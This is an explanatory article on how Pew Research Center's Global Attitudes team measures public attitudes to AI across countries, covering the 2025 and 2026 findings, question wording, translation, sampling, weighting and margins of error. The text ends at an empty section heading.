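# How Richard Wike's Pew Team Measures Attitudes to AI Across Countries

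## The surveys, the people who run them and the main findings

The Global Attitudes Survey is the Pew Research Center's yearly survey of adults in many countries. It mainly covers international affairs, including what people think of the United States, China and their leaders. In spring 2025 interviewers also asked about artificial intelligence (AI), and Pew published the answers from 25 countries. When they asked again in spring 2026, the number of countries rose to 37. The answers show how much people in each country have heard about AI, whether its spread worries or excites them, and whom they trust to regulate it. In 2026 Pew added questions about how people expect AI to affect jobs and economic inequality.

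Pew, based in Washington, D.C., calls itself a nonpartisan "fact tank" and takes no policy positions. It is a subsidiary of the Pew Charitable Trusts, its main funder.

### Who does the work

Richard Wike directs Global Attitudes Research at Pew. His Pew Research Center staff page, *Richard Wike*, lists America's global image, the rise of China, democracy and globalization among his subjects. He has a doctorate in political science from Emory University and earlier handled international and corporate clients at the polling firm Greenberg Quinlan Rosner Research, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Richard Wike*.

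The team mostly studies how countries see one another, and AI is one of its many topics. This probably shaped its choice of questions. Much of the 2025 material on AI is about trust in the European Union, the United States and China to regulate it, and the team already tracks opinion of all three.

Wike directs the research but does not write every report. The first of the two AI reports, *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), appeared in October 2025 and presented results from 25 countries. Jacob Poushter is an associate director of the team. Moira Fagan was then a research associate and Manolo Corichi a research analyst. Wike is one of 31 contributors listed in the acknowledgments. The list also gives some idea of how Pew divides the work. Besides the analysts who write about the results, it includes an associate director for international research methods,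 three methodologists and two managers of survey panels.

The second report, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, came out in September 2026. Laura Silver, the team's other associate director, wrote it with Wike, Fagan and Lippert.

Three outside organisations, Gallup, Langer Research Associates and the Social Research Centre, direct the interviewing abroad. Pew's own staff do not conduct these interviews, either in person or by phone. The same three organisations directed the interviewing in 2026, according to the methodology published with Pew Research Center's *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, another report from that year's survey.

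Pew surveys Americans separately, through its American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom it recruits by drawing home addresses at random and who have agreed to take surveys regularly. Other Pew researchers use the same panel for domestic studies of AI. For example, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on a US survey from June 2026, and neither McClain nor Park is among the contributors to the 2025 global report. A Pew figure on American opinion of AI may therefore come from Wike's team or from colleagues who study only the United States.

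### Four terms

With each survey, Pew publishes a topline, a table with the exact wording of every question and the percentage who gave each answer, including those who gave none. In a topline from August 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported six years of Americans' answers to a question about how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. In June 2026, 9% were more excited than concerned, 52% were more concerned than excited, 37% were equally excited and concerned, and 1% gave no answer. According to a footnote, the question was worded differently in 2021. The charts in Pew's reports usually leave out people who did not answer, but the topline shows their share.

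In a probability sample, researchers select people at random, for example by drawing addresses or telephone numbers, so that nearly every adult in the population has a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. In an opt-in web poll, people volunteer, so nobody can calculate how likely any given person was to be included.

Pew surveys people by telephone, face to face or online, and the choice of mode depends on the country. In 2025 it telephoned people in 13 countries, most of them in Europe, and interviewed people face to face in 10 others. Australians answered through an online panel, and Americans online or by phone.

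Most of Pew's headline numbers are cross-country medians, the middle figure when the countries' percentages are put in order. In 2025 the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI ran from 50% in the United States and Italy down to 16% in South Korea. The median was 34%, the figure for the Netherlands, which ranked thirteenth of the 25 countries. Each country counts once, so India has the same weight as Greece, and a median of 34% does not mean that 34% of all the people in those countries are more concerned than excited. Pew also takes the median separately for each answer, so the medians for one question can come from different countries and need not add up to 100%.

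### The 2025 wave

Interviewers spoke to 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between January 8 and April 26, 2025, an average of about 1,200 per country. The countries are ten in Europe, three in Latin America, three in sub-Saharan Africa, and India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Israel, Turkey and Canada.

For the United States, Pew used two panel surveys. It asked 3,605 adults in late March about trust in regulators, and 5,023 in June about awareness and concern. Pew could not directly compare the two samples, so it left the United States out of some of the analysis.

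Most people had at least heard of AI. The medians were 34% who had heard or read a lot about it, 47% who had heard a little and 14% who had heard nothing at all. National wealth strongly predicts awareness. Across the 25 countries, Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 (1 would be perfect) between income per head and the share who had heard a lot. That share was highest in Japan, at 53%, and lowest in Kenya, at 12%. South Korea is an exception, a rich country where only 21% had heard a lot.

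Asked how they felt about AI, a median of 34% of people were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Mixed feelings were the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries, and excitement was not the most common answer in any of them. Answers varied widely between countries, as these examples from the 2025 report show.

| Country | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust own country to regulate AI |
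|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Italy | 45% | 50% | 37% | 12% | 37% |
| Greece | 34% | 47% | 39% | 10% | 22% |
| Kenya | 12% | 31% | 43% | 17% | 54% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |
| Japan | 53% | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| Israel | 36% | 21% | 34% | 29% | 72% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 39% | 16% | 89% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |
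| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 34% | 42% | 16% | 55% |

Similar shares of Germans and Americans had heard about AI, but far more Americans were mainly concerned about it. Kenyans had heard the least, yet their level of concern was close to the median. How much people in a country have heard about AI is evidently not enough to predict how worried they are. Few South Koreans were mainly concerned, but 61% said they were equally concerned and excited, so most still had some concern.

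Within countries, age made a large difference. In Greece, 59% of adults aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 18% of those under 35. The older group was also more concerned in most of the other countries, though the gap in the United States was only seven points. In some countries, women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned (47% against 32% in the United Kingdom). People with less education were also more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the countries. Those who had heard a lot about AI tended to be more excited about it.

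Pew also asked how much people trust four authorities to regulate AI effectively. The median share with "a lot" or "some" trust was 55% for people's own country, 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Median distrust was lowest for people's own country, at 32%, and highest for China, at 60%.

Countries varied widely around the 55% figure. In India 89% of adults trusted their own country, including 71% who had a lot of trust in it, while in Greece only 22% trusted theirs. Americans split almost evenly, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not, and the split was partly partisan. Trust was 54% among Republicans and people who lean Republican, compared with 36% on the Democratic side. Trust in the EU was high in some distant countries, such as Nigeria (72%), but low in some member states, including Greece (38%) and Italy (42%). More people trusted China than distrusted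 it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, but only 7% of Japanese adults trusted it.

Much of the trust in a foreign power as an AI regulator looks like trust in that power generally, and most people probably don't have the details of AI law in mind when they answer. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favorable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavorable view. Poushter and colleagues found the same kind of link in every surveyed country outside the United States, and between views of China and trust in China in all 25 countries. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 15% on the left.

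In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI had more trust in their own government's ability to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. The gap was widest in Greece, where 51% of the excited group trusted the government to regulate AI, compared with 16% of the concerned group.

### The 2026 wave

Pew published the second AI report on September 17, 2026. Interviews for the spring survey ran from February 8 to May 13, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026), which draws on the same survey. The survey was much larger than the previous year's. Baptist News Global's *Worldwide, both Israel and Netanyahu are not liked* gives a total of 44,657 respondents for Pew's report on opinions of Israel, which is also from spring 2026 and covers three dozen countries. The number of respondents behind the AI results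 is probably of the same order.

Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert asked again about awareness, concern and trust in regulators, and summed up the answers to their new questions as pessimistic about jobs and economic inequality. They asked people whether they expected AI to lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in their country over the next 20 years. A median of 46% expected fewer jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026), a news report on Pew's results. The medians for the other answers were 13% for little difference, 9% for more jobs and 25% for "not sure".

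More people expected job losses than job gains in 34 of the 37 countries. South Korea and Australia had the highest shares expecting fewer jobs, both at 76%, followed by the United States at 71%. In Nigeria, 27% expected more jobs and 26% expected fewer. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was the more common answer.

The American figure of 71% also appears in the topline for the US panel survey of June 22–28, 2026, so it seems to come from that survey and not from the spring interviews. Pew had asked Americans the jobs question once before, in August 2024, when 64% expected fewer jobs. It had not asked the question before in any other country. Americans became more pessimistic about jobs over those two years, but their general concern hardly changed. The share who were more concerned than excited was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Among young adults, however, McClain and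 Park found that concern has continued to rise.

People in poorer countries were less likely to expect job losses. TechSpot suggested that people in richer countries fear for white-collar work in particular, which is plausible but is the outlet's own guess. In many middle-income countries, people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to expect fewer jobs, largely because poorer and less educated people were more often unsure. People who knew more about AI were also more worried about its effect on jobs. The 2025 finding that people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited about it is compatible with this, since a person can like a technology and still expect it to eliminate jobs.

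More people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor than to narrow it, and this view was again more common in richer countries.

Results for the older question about concern and excitement were close to those of 2025. In 2026, a median of 37% were more concerned than excited and 41% were equally both, though these medians cover a longer list of countries than the earlier ones. Pew wrote only of growing concern "in some places". Israel was the only country in 2026 where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned. This was also true of South Korea in 2025, by 22% to 16%, but not in 2026.

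South Korea had the lowest concern of any country in 2025 and tied for the highest expectation of job losses in 2026. Some of this may reflect a real change in opinion, since excitement there lost its lead, but opinion would have had to move extraordinarily fast to explain all of it. It seems more likely that many South Koreans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still have mixed feelings about the technology overall.

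## Wording and translating the questions

Pew writes its questions in English, and outside agencies translate them for each country. The 2025 questions on awareness, feelings and trust appear as Q30, Q31 and Q32 in the topline, Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025).

### Awareness (Q30)

Interviewers first describe AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", and give the example of "recognizing speech or pictures". Then they ask whether people have heard or read "a lot, a little, or nothing at all" about it.

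The definition matters most for people who have never come across the term. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing at all about AI, as had 43% in Indonesia and 35% in India, where another 19% gave no answer. Without a definition, some of these people might have taken the later questions to be about robots or computers in general.

However, Pew used almost the same description in a US survey in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and it suits the AI of that time, such as voice assistants and software that recognizes faces in photographs. It doesn't mention chatbots, which answer questions and write text, or agents, which carry out whole tasks on a computer with little supervision. A German who has read a lot about AI probably ignores the description and thinks of whatever has been in the news. A Kenyan who has heard nothing about AI has only the description to go on, so the two may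 have quite different technologies in mind when they answer.

Pew still has a good reason to keep the wording the same. Silver, Wike, Fagan and Lippert reported growing awareness of AI in 2026, and a new definition would make such a trend hard to interpret.

"A lot" and "a little" also depend on each person's own standard. People in a country where AI is constantly in the news may feel they have heard only a little compared with their neighbors. This might partly explain why just 21% of South Koreans said "a lot".

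### Feelings (Q31)

Interviewers next ask how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" makes people feel. They offer three answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited.

The answers show the balance between two feelings but not how strong either is. Someone who is slightly uneasy about AI and not at all excited gives the same answer as someone who is terrified of it. The middle answer is even harder to interpret because there is no "neither" option, so it suits people who feel little hope or fear as well as people who feel a lot of both. The 61% of South Koreans who chose it may include many of each group.

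Pew could measure how strongly people feel by asking about concern and excitement separately, each on a scale from "not at all" to "very". That would take two questions instead of one, and the new answers would not be comparable with those Americans have given since 2021.

The phrase "in daily life" prompts people to think of ordinary uses of AI, such as customer service or phone apps. A person who likes these uses but fears AI weapons could reasonably answer "more excited".

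The order of the answers can also matter, since some people tend to choose whichever they see or hear first. Pew therefore varies the order in its US surveys, according to its August 2026 topline. Some people get "more excited" first and others get "more concerned" first, while the middle answer always comes last.

Many people answer this question without having heard of AI. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about AI, but only 10% gave no answer, so at least about 39% of Kenyan adults must have learned of AI from the interviewer and then said how its growing use made them feel. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer someone makes up on the spot without a prior opinion. Some of these people may have reacted sensibly to the definition, but their answers are unlikely to be stable.

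### Trust, and the option of being unsure (Q32)

Interviewers ask how much trust people have in the United States, China, the EU and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". The options run from "a lot of trust" to "no trust at all", and the interviewer finishes with "or are you not sure?"

This scale does record how strong people's trust is. Indonesians and Israelis are about equally likely to trust their own countries (74% and 72%), but 39% of Israelis have a lot of trust, compared with 28% of Indonesians.

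The word "effectively" is less clear. One person may take it to mean strict rules that prevent harm and another light rules that let companies grow, and both can say they trust their country to regulate AI effectively. The answers therefore can't show how much regulation people want. The question also refers to countries rather than governments, so people have to decide whether it means the current leaders or the state in general.

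The "not sure" option makes the trust question hard to compare with the feelings question. Interviewers offer that option when they ask about trust, but when they ask about feelings, people without a view have to volunteer that they don't know, and the topline groups them with those who refuse to answer. The table gives the results for seven countries in 2025.

| Country | No answer on feelings (Q31) | Not sure about own country (Q32) | Not sure about the EU (Q32) |
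|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1% | 21% | 37% |
| South Korea | 1% | 15% | 24% |
| Sweden | 2% | 16% | 18% |
| Argentina | 6% | 23% | 34% |
| Kenya | 10% | 18% | 22% |
| Israel | 16% | 7% | 10% |
| India | 26% | 3% | 17% |

Nearly all Japanese adults said how AI made them feel, but a fifth were not sure whether they trusted their own country to regulate it. Part of the difference is probably because regulation is harder to judge than one's own feelings. But some of the adults who described their feelings might have said "not sure" if the interviewer had offered that option.

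The pattern in India is the reverse. About a quarter of Indians gave no answer to the question about their feelings, but only 3% were unsure on the question about their own country. They could apparently answer the second question from their general trust in India, without knowing anything about AI.

People don't seem to answer "not sure" just to get through the interview faster. If they did, the share giving that answer would be about the same for every authority, but in Japan it was 20% for China and 37% for the EU.

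How respondents can say they are unsure depends on the question and on whether they answer by telephone or online. In the questionnaire for its June 2026 survey of Americans, Pew Research Center (2026) tells telephone interviewers to read out "Or are you not sure?" when it is a listed answer. When it isn't, they may record "don't know" but must not read it aloud. People who answer online see "Not sure" only when Pew offers it, and otherwise they can only skip the question.

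If interviewers offer "not sure" as an answer, fewer people will invent an opinion. But people who lean one way, and would say so if pressed, can choose it too.

### Jobs (2026)

The American version of the jobs question begins "Thinking about the U.S. over the next 20 years". Like the trust question, it lists "not sure" among the answers.

In Pew Research Center's June 2026 US survey, 14% of respondents were not sure how AI would affect jobs. Only 1% gave no answer when asked how they felt about AI, a question that did not offer "not sure" as an option. The share expecting fewer jobs rose seven points from 2024, and the increase seems to have come mostly from Americans who had expected little change or were undecided. "Not much difference" fell from 14% to 10% and "not sure" from 16% to 14%, while "more jobs" stayed at 5%.

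The share of people who were not sure reportedly passed 35% in eight middle-income countries, compared with a median of 25%. Where so many people are unsure, a low share expecting job losses does not mean that the public thinks jobs are safe. Pew's "not sure" category may include both people who have never thought about the question and people who have decided that nobody can predict 20 years ahead.

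The question also leaves out the size of the change, so "fewer jobs" could mean anything from a slight decline to mass unemployment. People who expect fewer jobs in their country may still feel secure in their own jobs.

### Earlier wordings

Pew had asked about AI abroad once before, in its international science survey, which covered 20 places between October 2019 and March 2020 (Pew Research Center, 2020). Pew described AI as "the use of computer systems designed to imitate human behaviors" and asked whether the development of AI had been a good or a bad thing for society. A median of 53% called it a good thing and 33% a bad thing. Opinion of robots that take over human jobs was more evenly divided, with 48% calling them a good thing and 42% a bad thing.

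These results can't be joined to the new series. The 53% who called AI a good thing were asked what it had done for society, while the 16% who were mainly excited in 2025 were asked about their own feelings as its use grows. Someone can think that AI has been good for society and still be more concerned than excited, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that enthusiasm collapsed. The newer question also has a middle answer, which a median of 42% chose. The lists of countries differ as well, and the older one included no African countries.

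The 2019–20 and 2025 results can still be compared loosely. In 2019–20, majorities in most of the Asian places surveyed thought AI was good for society. In 2025, concern in India, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea was below the 25-country median. Asian publics seem relatively favorable to AI in both surveys, so the pattern is less likely to be a product of either question's wording.

Pew has also changed the wording of the feelings question in the United States. In November 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included the definition with speech and pictures. By December 2022 it had dropped the definition and asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)". The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose only from 37% to 38%, and the excited share fell from 18% to 15%. The large increase in concern, to 52%, came in the summer of 2023, when the wording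 was the same as in December 2022.

This suggests that the name and the definition made little difference to Americans' answers, but opinion may have shifted during those 13 months and hidden an effect of the new words. Researchers could rule this out with an experiment that splits one sample at random and uses a different name for the technology in each half at the same time. Any difference larger than chance would produce would then come from the name.

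### From English into other languages

Pew has no team of trained linguists on its staff, so it hires two outside agencies for each international project. According to Pew Research Center's *How we translate survey questions to be fielded around the world*, the local agency that conducts the survey also translates the questionnaire, and a separate firm checks the result. The work goes roughly like this:

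1. Pew drafts the questions in conversational English, because interviewers in most countries will read them aloud.
2. Linguists look for English phrases that will be hard to translate, and Pew adds notes for the translators. In one Indian survey, Pew asked which of two statements was "closer to" people's opinion. Translators might have taken this to mean physical distance, so Pew offered "most similar to" as an alternative.
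3. The local agency translates the whole questionnaire.
4. The checking firm goes through the translation line by line, explains any disagreements and proposes other wordings. The translators reply, and the exchange usually takes at least two rounds. The firm also compares languages, so that translators handle the same problem in the same way.
5. Pew's researchers settle any remaining disputes and approve the final text.
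6. Pew tests the translated questions before the main survey. In India it ran 100 trial interviews with speakers of 16 languages, and the interviewers reported which questions people misunderstood and which were awkward to read out.

The Indian examples come from a large study of religion and national identity, and Pew may test its yearly survey less thoroughly. The yearly survey does get the advance check on its English wording, which translators call a translatability assessment, according to *Surveys and Opinion Polls*, a blog by the translation company cApStAn.

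When Pew repeats a question, it reuses the earlier translation so that results stay comparable over time, according to Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire Design and Translation* (2021). This also keeps poor translations in use, but correcting them can prevent comparisons with earlier results. In the World Values Survey, changes in translation between waves made it impossible to study trends in some countries, according to *Translation* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), a chapter of guidelines for cross-national surveys.

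Pew always translates into a country's national or dominant language. It chooses any other languages based on how many people speak them and where those people live, and it consults local partners about minorities. In 2019 the Global Attitudes Survey used more than 45 languages in 34 countries. Some other surveys have a fixed rule. Afrobarometer and the European Social Survey, for example, require a translation for any language group likely to make up at least 5% of the sample.

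### Why back translation lost ground

Back translation used to be the standard way to check a translated questionnaire. One translator puts the questionnaire into, say, Hindi, and another, working separately, puts the Hindi back into English. Researchers then compare the two English versions. The method is cheap, and researchers who don't know Hindi can use it.

The main weakness of back translation is that a good second translator can hide the first one's mistakes. If the Hindi is stiff and too literal, a skilled translator will still understand the intended meaning and write natural English, so the researchers will find nothing wrong. A bad back translation can also make a good questionnaire look faulty. Even when the method detects a real problem, it doesn't show how to fix it.

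Back translation can miss wording that respondents don't understand. Mohler and colleagues report an example from the European Social Survey, where translators working in one language rendered "herbal remedies" with the technical word for phytotherapy. An independent assessor judged this correct, but most people probably did not understand it. Back translation would very likely have missed the problem too, because the word keeps its meaning when translated back into English and respondents take no part in the check.

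Pew had a similar problem in India, where it wanted to ask whether people's children ever read scripture. The first Hindi version referred specifically to Hindu scriptures, although Muslims and Christians would be asked the question too. The checking firm suggested a more general term. A back translator could easily have translated the original Hindi as "scripture," which would have hidden the mistake.

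Survey researchers now generally prefer team translation. At least two translators work independently, then discuss their drafts with reviewers who know both languages and understand surveys. Another expert approves the final version, and the team tests it on a small group and documents its decisions. Having two drafts lets the reviewers choose between alternatives, and reading them aloud helps reveal words that people write but rarely say.

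Pew calls its translation procedure a team approach, and it does include review, a final decision by experts, testing and documentation. But the local agency appears to produce only one translation for the other firm to criticize. Mohler and colleagues recommend at least two drafts, partly because reviewers who start with one tend to become attached to its wording.

### "Concerned" and "excited" in other languages

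Pew's two descriptions of its procedure include no translations of "artificial intelligence", "concerned" or "excited", so readers can't use them to check the AI questions in particular languages. The feelings question looks especially hard to translate. For "excited", the similar Spanish word *excitado* often means sexually aroused, and the German *aufgeregt* can mean nervous. Translators would have to use something closer to "enthusiastic" or "hopeful" instead, which is not quite the same feeling. "Concerned" can become milder or stronger, depending on whether the translator chooses a word for interest, worry or fear.

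Such choices can change the results. Mohler and colleagues describe an analysis of five health surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the United States, which found that inconsistent translations of the word "fair" changed how people rated their health. The scale in the trust question might have the same problem, since "some trust" and "not too much trust" are close in meaning even in English.

Translation can't explain all the differences between countries, though. The share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 50% in the United States, 49% in Australia and 39% in the United Kingdom, an 11-point range among countries where most people heard or read the question in English. In Spain, Argentina and Mexico, where Spanish is the main language, the share ranged from 35% to 39%.

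It is harder to say how much translation contributes to South Korea's 16%. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people fluent in both Korean and English to answer in one language or the other. If those who answered in Korean were much less likely to say they were mainly concerned, the translation would probably be part of the explanation.

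## Choosing respondents and interviewing them

Pew Research Center's international surveys are meant to represent adults aged 18 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons. A country's sample usually has at least 1,000 people, according to Pew's *International Surveys*. Pew telephones people in countries where phone polling is well established and phones are common enough to reach a cross-section of the public. In most other countries, interviewers go to people's homes. Pew doesn't use opt-in web panels abroad because it doubts that the volunteers are representative and knows of no established way to check such panels' accuracy across countries, according to its *Survey Mode and Sample Design*.

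### Telephone surveys

In the 13 countries that Pew surveyed by phone in 2025, interviewers called randomly generated numbers, which can reach people who aren't in any directory. They called only mobiles in Hungary, Poland and South Korea, and both landlines and mobiles in the other ten countries. In those ten, landlines made up between 10% (Sweden) and 41% (Greece) of the sample, according to Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology*. Interviewers tried each number up to five times.

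A mobile phone usually belongs to one person, so the interviewer speaks to whoever answers, if they are an adult and own the phone. Several adults may share a landline, so in most countries the interviewer asks how many adults live in the household, then uses a random procedure to select either the person on the line or another adult. In Canada the interviewer asks for the youngest man or the youngest woman at home, with the sex chosen at random. This is quicker, but it can't select people who are out at the time.

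Phone surveys miss people who have no phone, never answer unknown numbers or refuse to take part. They also miss a few remote places, such as Canada's three northern territories and France's overseas regions. Mobile-only samples leave out adults who have only a landline, most of whom are probably old. Leaving them out could affect the AI results in South Korea, where 52% of adults under 35 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

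Pew corrects part of the problem with weights, which make some people's answers count for more than others'. When Pew calls a landline shared by three adults, each is a third as likely to be picked as someone who lives alone would be, so the chosen adult's answer counts for more. Pew then adjusts the whole sample to match official statistics on gender, age, education and region. If people without much schooling make up 40% of a country but only 20% of its sample, each of them counts about twice.

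Weighting can't correct for differences that Pew doesn't measure or doesn't include in the weights. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly were more likely to have heard a lot about AI and to be mainly excited about it. Pew weights its American sample by how often people use the internet, but not its samples in the other 24 countries. If a phone survey there reaches too many heavy internet users of a given age and education, their views will count for too much.

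### Face-to-face surveys, and how India's sample was drawn

In 2025 India had 3,545 respondents, the largest sample outside the United States. Pew's contractors chose them in stages:

1. They divided the country by region and into urban and rural areas.
2. They drew 250 villages and city wards from across the country, plus 100 from subdistricts where most people are Muslim.
3. Interviewers visited homes in each village or ward. In face-to-face surveys generally, they go to addresses drawn from a register or, if there isn't one, follow a "random walk", a set route on which they stop at regular intervals, such as every fifth home.
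4. At each home, a computer picked one adult at random from everyone aged 18 and over who lived there, including people who were out.
5. Interviewers made up to three attempts to interview that person.

This is about ten interviews per village or ward. The extra 100 places let Pew study Muslims in more detail, and the weights reduce their share of the national results to its true level.

In India, interviewers worked in 12 languages between February 7 and April 21. They did not go to Manipur, Meghalaya, Mizoram, Nagaland, Sikkim, the Andaman and Nicobar Islands or Lakshadweep, or to areas cut off by bad weather or security problems. These seven states and territories have about 1% of the country's population, so leaving them out can hardly change the national figures.

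Interviewing people in clusters saves a lot of travel, but neighbors tend to give similar answers. In a village with poor internet access, all ten people interviewed may have heard nothing about AI, so the tenth interview adds little to the first nine. Researchers usually measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering and weighting raise a sample's variance above that of a simple random sample. The part due to clustering is roughly 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of interviews per cluster and ρ is the correlation between neighbors' answers. With ten interviews per cluster and a correlation of 0.05, this is 1.45.

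India's total design effect was 3.20, partly because Pew had to weight down the extra interviews in Muslim areas. Dividing the 3,545 interviews by 3.20 gives about 1,100, so the Indian survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points.

Interviewers on a random walk have some discretion over which homes they visit, and skipping those with locked gates or guard dogs will change the sample. In Turkey, Pew avoided this by drawing addresses at random from a list.

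Some other countries had more serious gaps in coverage than India. In Nigeria, interviewers stayed out of Adamawa, Borno, Yobe and parts of Taraba for security reasons. Nigeria was also the only country in 2025 where Pew did not weight by education. People with more education tend to know more about AI, so if interviewers reached too many of them, the survey will have overstated how much Nigerians have heard about it.

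### The panels in Australia and the United States

Recruiters choose whom to invite to both countries' panels, so neither is opt-in. The Australian panel, Life in Australia, recruits people through random phone numbers, text messages and postal addresses. Pew surveyed 1,829 of its members in March 2025, 99% of them online.

Pew draws the addresses for the American Trends Panel from a Postal Service file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter and a small payment and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. Panel members who don't take surveys online can answer by phone, as 181 of the 5,023 respondents did in June 2025.

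Few of the people Pew approaches end up answering a given survey. For the wave of March 2026, Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports these rates:

- 12% of those approached answered the recruitment survey.
- 74% of those then invited agreed to join the panel.
- 40% of those who joined were still active.
- 87% of the active members whom Pew sampled completed the survey.

Multiplied together, these give a cumulative response rate of 3%. The 2025 surveys had the same rate.

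The results could still be accurate with a response rate of 3%, since the few who answer may have much the same opinions as everyone else. But a rate this low makes the results depend heavily on the weighting. Pew adjusts the American sample for many more characteristics than it uses abroad, including religion, party, volunteer work and how people voted in 2024. Volunteer work is a sensible choice because people who join survey panels are probably more public-spirited than average. But people who distrust institutions may be less likely to join, and adjusting for party and voting would only partly correct this. The remaining bias would affect answers about trust in regulators more than answers about awareness.

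Pew's published descriptions of its phone and face-to-face samples give design effects but no response rates, so readers can't tell whether a 3% response rate is lower than, for example, Italy's.

### Two American samples in 2025

Pew asked one sample of Americans the trust question in March 2025 and a separate sample the other AI questions in June. Poushter and colleagues give margins of error of ±1.9 points for the March sample and ±1.6 for the June one.

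In March, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, and in June, 50% were more concerned than excited about it. Each result is sound on its own, but nobody can cross-tabulate the two, so the share who were both trusting and concerned could in principle be anything from 0% to 44%. The United States therefore can't be one of the 19 countries where excited people trusted their government more than concerned people did.

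Pew could still compare trust by party, because it knows the party of everyone in the March sample. In June 2026 it ran a panel survey called "Global AI", according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026). That survey seems to have included both the feelings question and the jobs question, so researchers should be able to relate Americans' answers to the two.

### Working out the margin of error

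For a percentage p from n interviews, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(design effect × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 1,000 interviews, a result of 50% and a design effect of 2, the margin of error is ±4.4 points. If clustering and weighting had not increased the variance, it would be ±3.1.

The margin of error for the difference between two countries is larger than for either country's figure, because both figures could be off. It is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so if each country's margin is ±4.4 points, the margin for the difference is ±6.2 points.

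A design effect of 2 is about right for Pew's face-to-face surveys, where it ranged from 1.68 in Israel to 3.20 in India in 2025. Most phone surveys have lower design effects because their samples aren't clustered. Italy's phone survey is an exception at 2.18, which suggests that its sample needed heavy weighting.

Six countries had the highest shares of people more concerned than excited about AI in 2025. Readers can use the countries' published margins of error to check whether sampling error could explain their order.

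| Country | More concerned | Interviews | Design effect | Margin of error | Gap from US | Margin for that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 5,023 | about 1.3 | ±1.6 | – | – |
| Italy | 50% | 1,007 | 2.18 | ±4.6 | 0 | ±4.9 |
| Australia | 49% | 1,829 | 1.21 | ±2.5 | 1 | ±3.0 |
| Brazil | 48% | 1,053 | 2.12 | ±4.4 | 2 | ±4.7 |
| Greece | 47% | 1,010 | 1.93 | ±4.3 | 3 | ±4.6 |
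| Canada | 45% | 1,024 | 1.36 | ±3.6 | 5 | ±3.9 |

The American design effect is inferred from the sample size and margin of error. Of the 15 possible pairs among the six countries, only the United States and Canada differ by more than the margin of error for their gap, and with that many comparisons, one such gap could easily occur by chance. The order of these six is therefore mostly noise, and "about half" is a fair description of nearly all of them. The 34-point difference between the United States and South Korea is far too large to be sampling error.

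Margins of error are wider for groups within a country than for the whole country. In the United Kingdom, 47% of women and 32% of men were mainly concerned about AI. If each sex made up half of the sample and the national design effect applied to both, the margin for the difference between them would be about ±8 points, so the 15-point gap is probably real. For a group of 200 people with a design effect of 2, the margin for a single percentage is nearly ±10 points.

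These figures cover sampling error only. They don't allow for confusing questions, bad translations or people who refuse to take part.

### Mode and national income overlap

A mode effect is a difference in answers caused by how people are interviewed, not by a difference in opinion. For example, people may be more polite about their government to an interviewer in their home than on a website.

In 2025, the 13 countries Pew surveyed by phone were all high-income, as were the two it surveyed through online panels, Australia and the United States. Nine of the ten countries it surveyed face-to-face were middle-income, and the exception was Israel. Comparing a rich country with a poorer one therefore almost always means comparing a phone or online survey with a face-to-face one.

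The median share of people more concerned than excited about AI was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. People in richer countries may be more worried about AI, but the five-point gap could also come entirely from the interview method if people give milder answers face to face.

Israel's results seem to support the second explanation. Israel is rich, but its interviews were face to face and only 21% of Israelis were mainly concerned. Brazil and South Korea don't fit the pattern of low concern in face-to-face interviews and high concern in phone interviews. In Brazil, 48% of people told interviewers in person that they were mainly concerned, about the same share as in Greece, where the survey was by phone. South Korea was also surveyed by phone and had the lowest figure, 16%.

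These three countries can't show whether the interview mode affected the answers, though, because nobody knows what their results would have been in another mode. Brazil might have reached 55% by phone. Israelis might be relaxed about AI because of their large technology industry, and might have given the same answers by phone. Larger differences in opinion could be hiding a mode effect of five or ten points in every one of these countries.

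Awareness is a safer comparison. The median share who had heard a lot about AI was about 43% in the high-income countries and 19% in the middle-income ones. A mode effect would have to be very large to explain that gap.

### What happened when Pew used two modes

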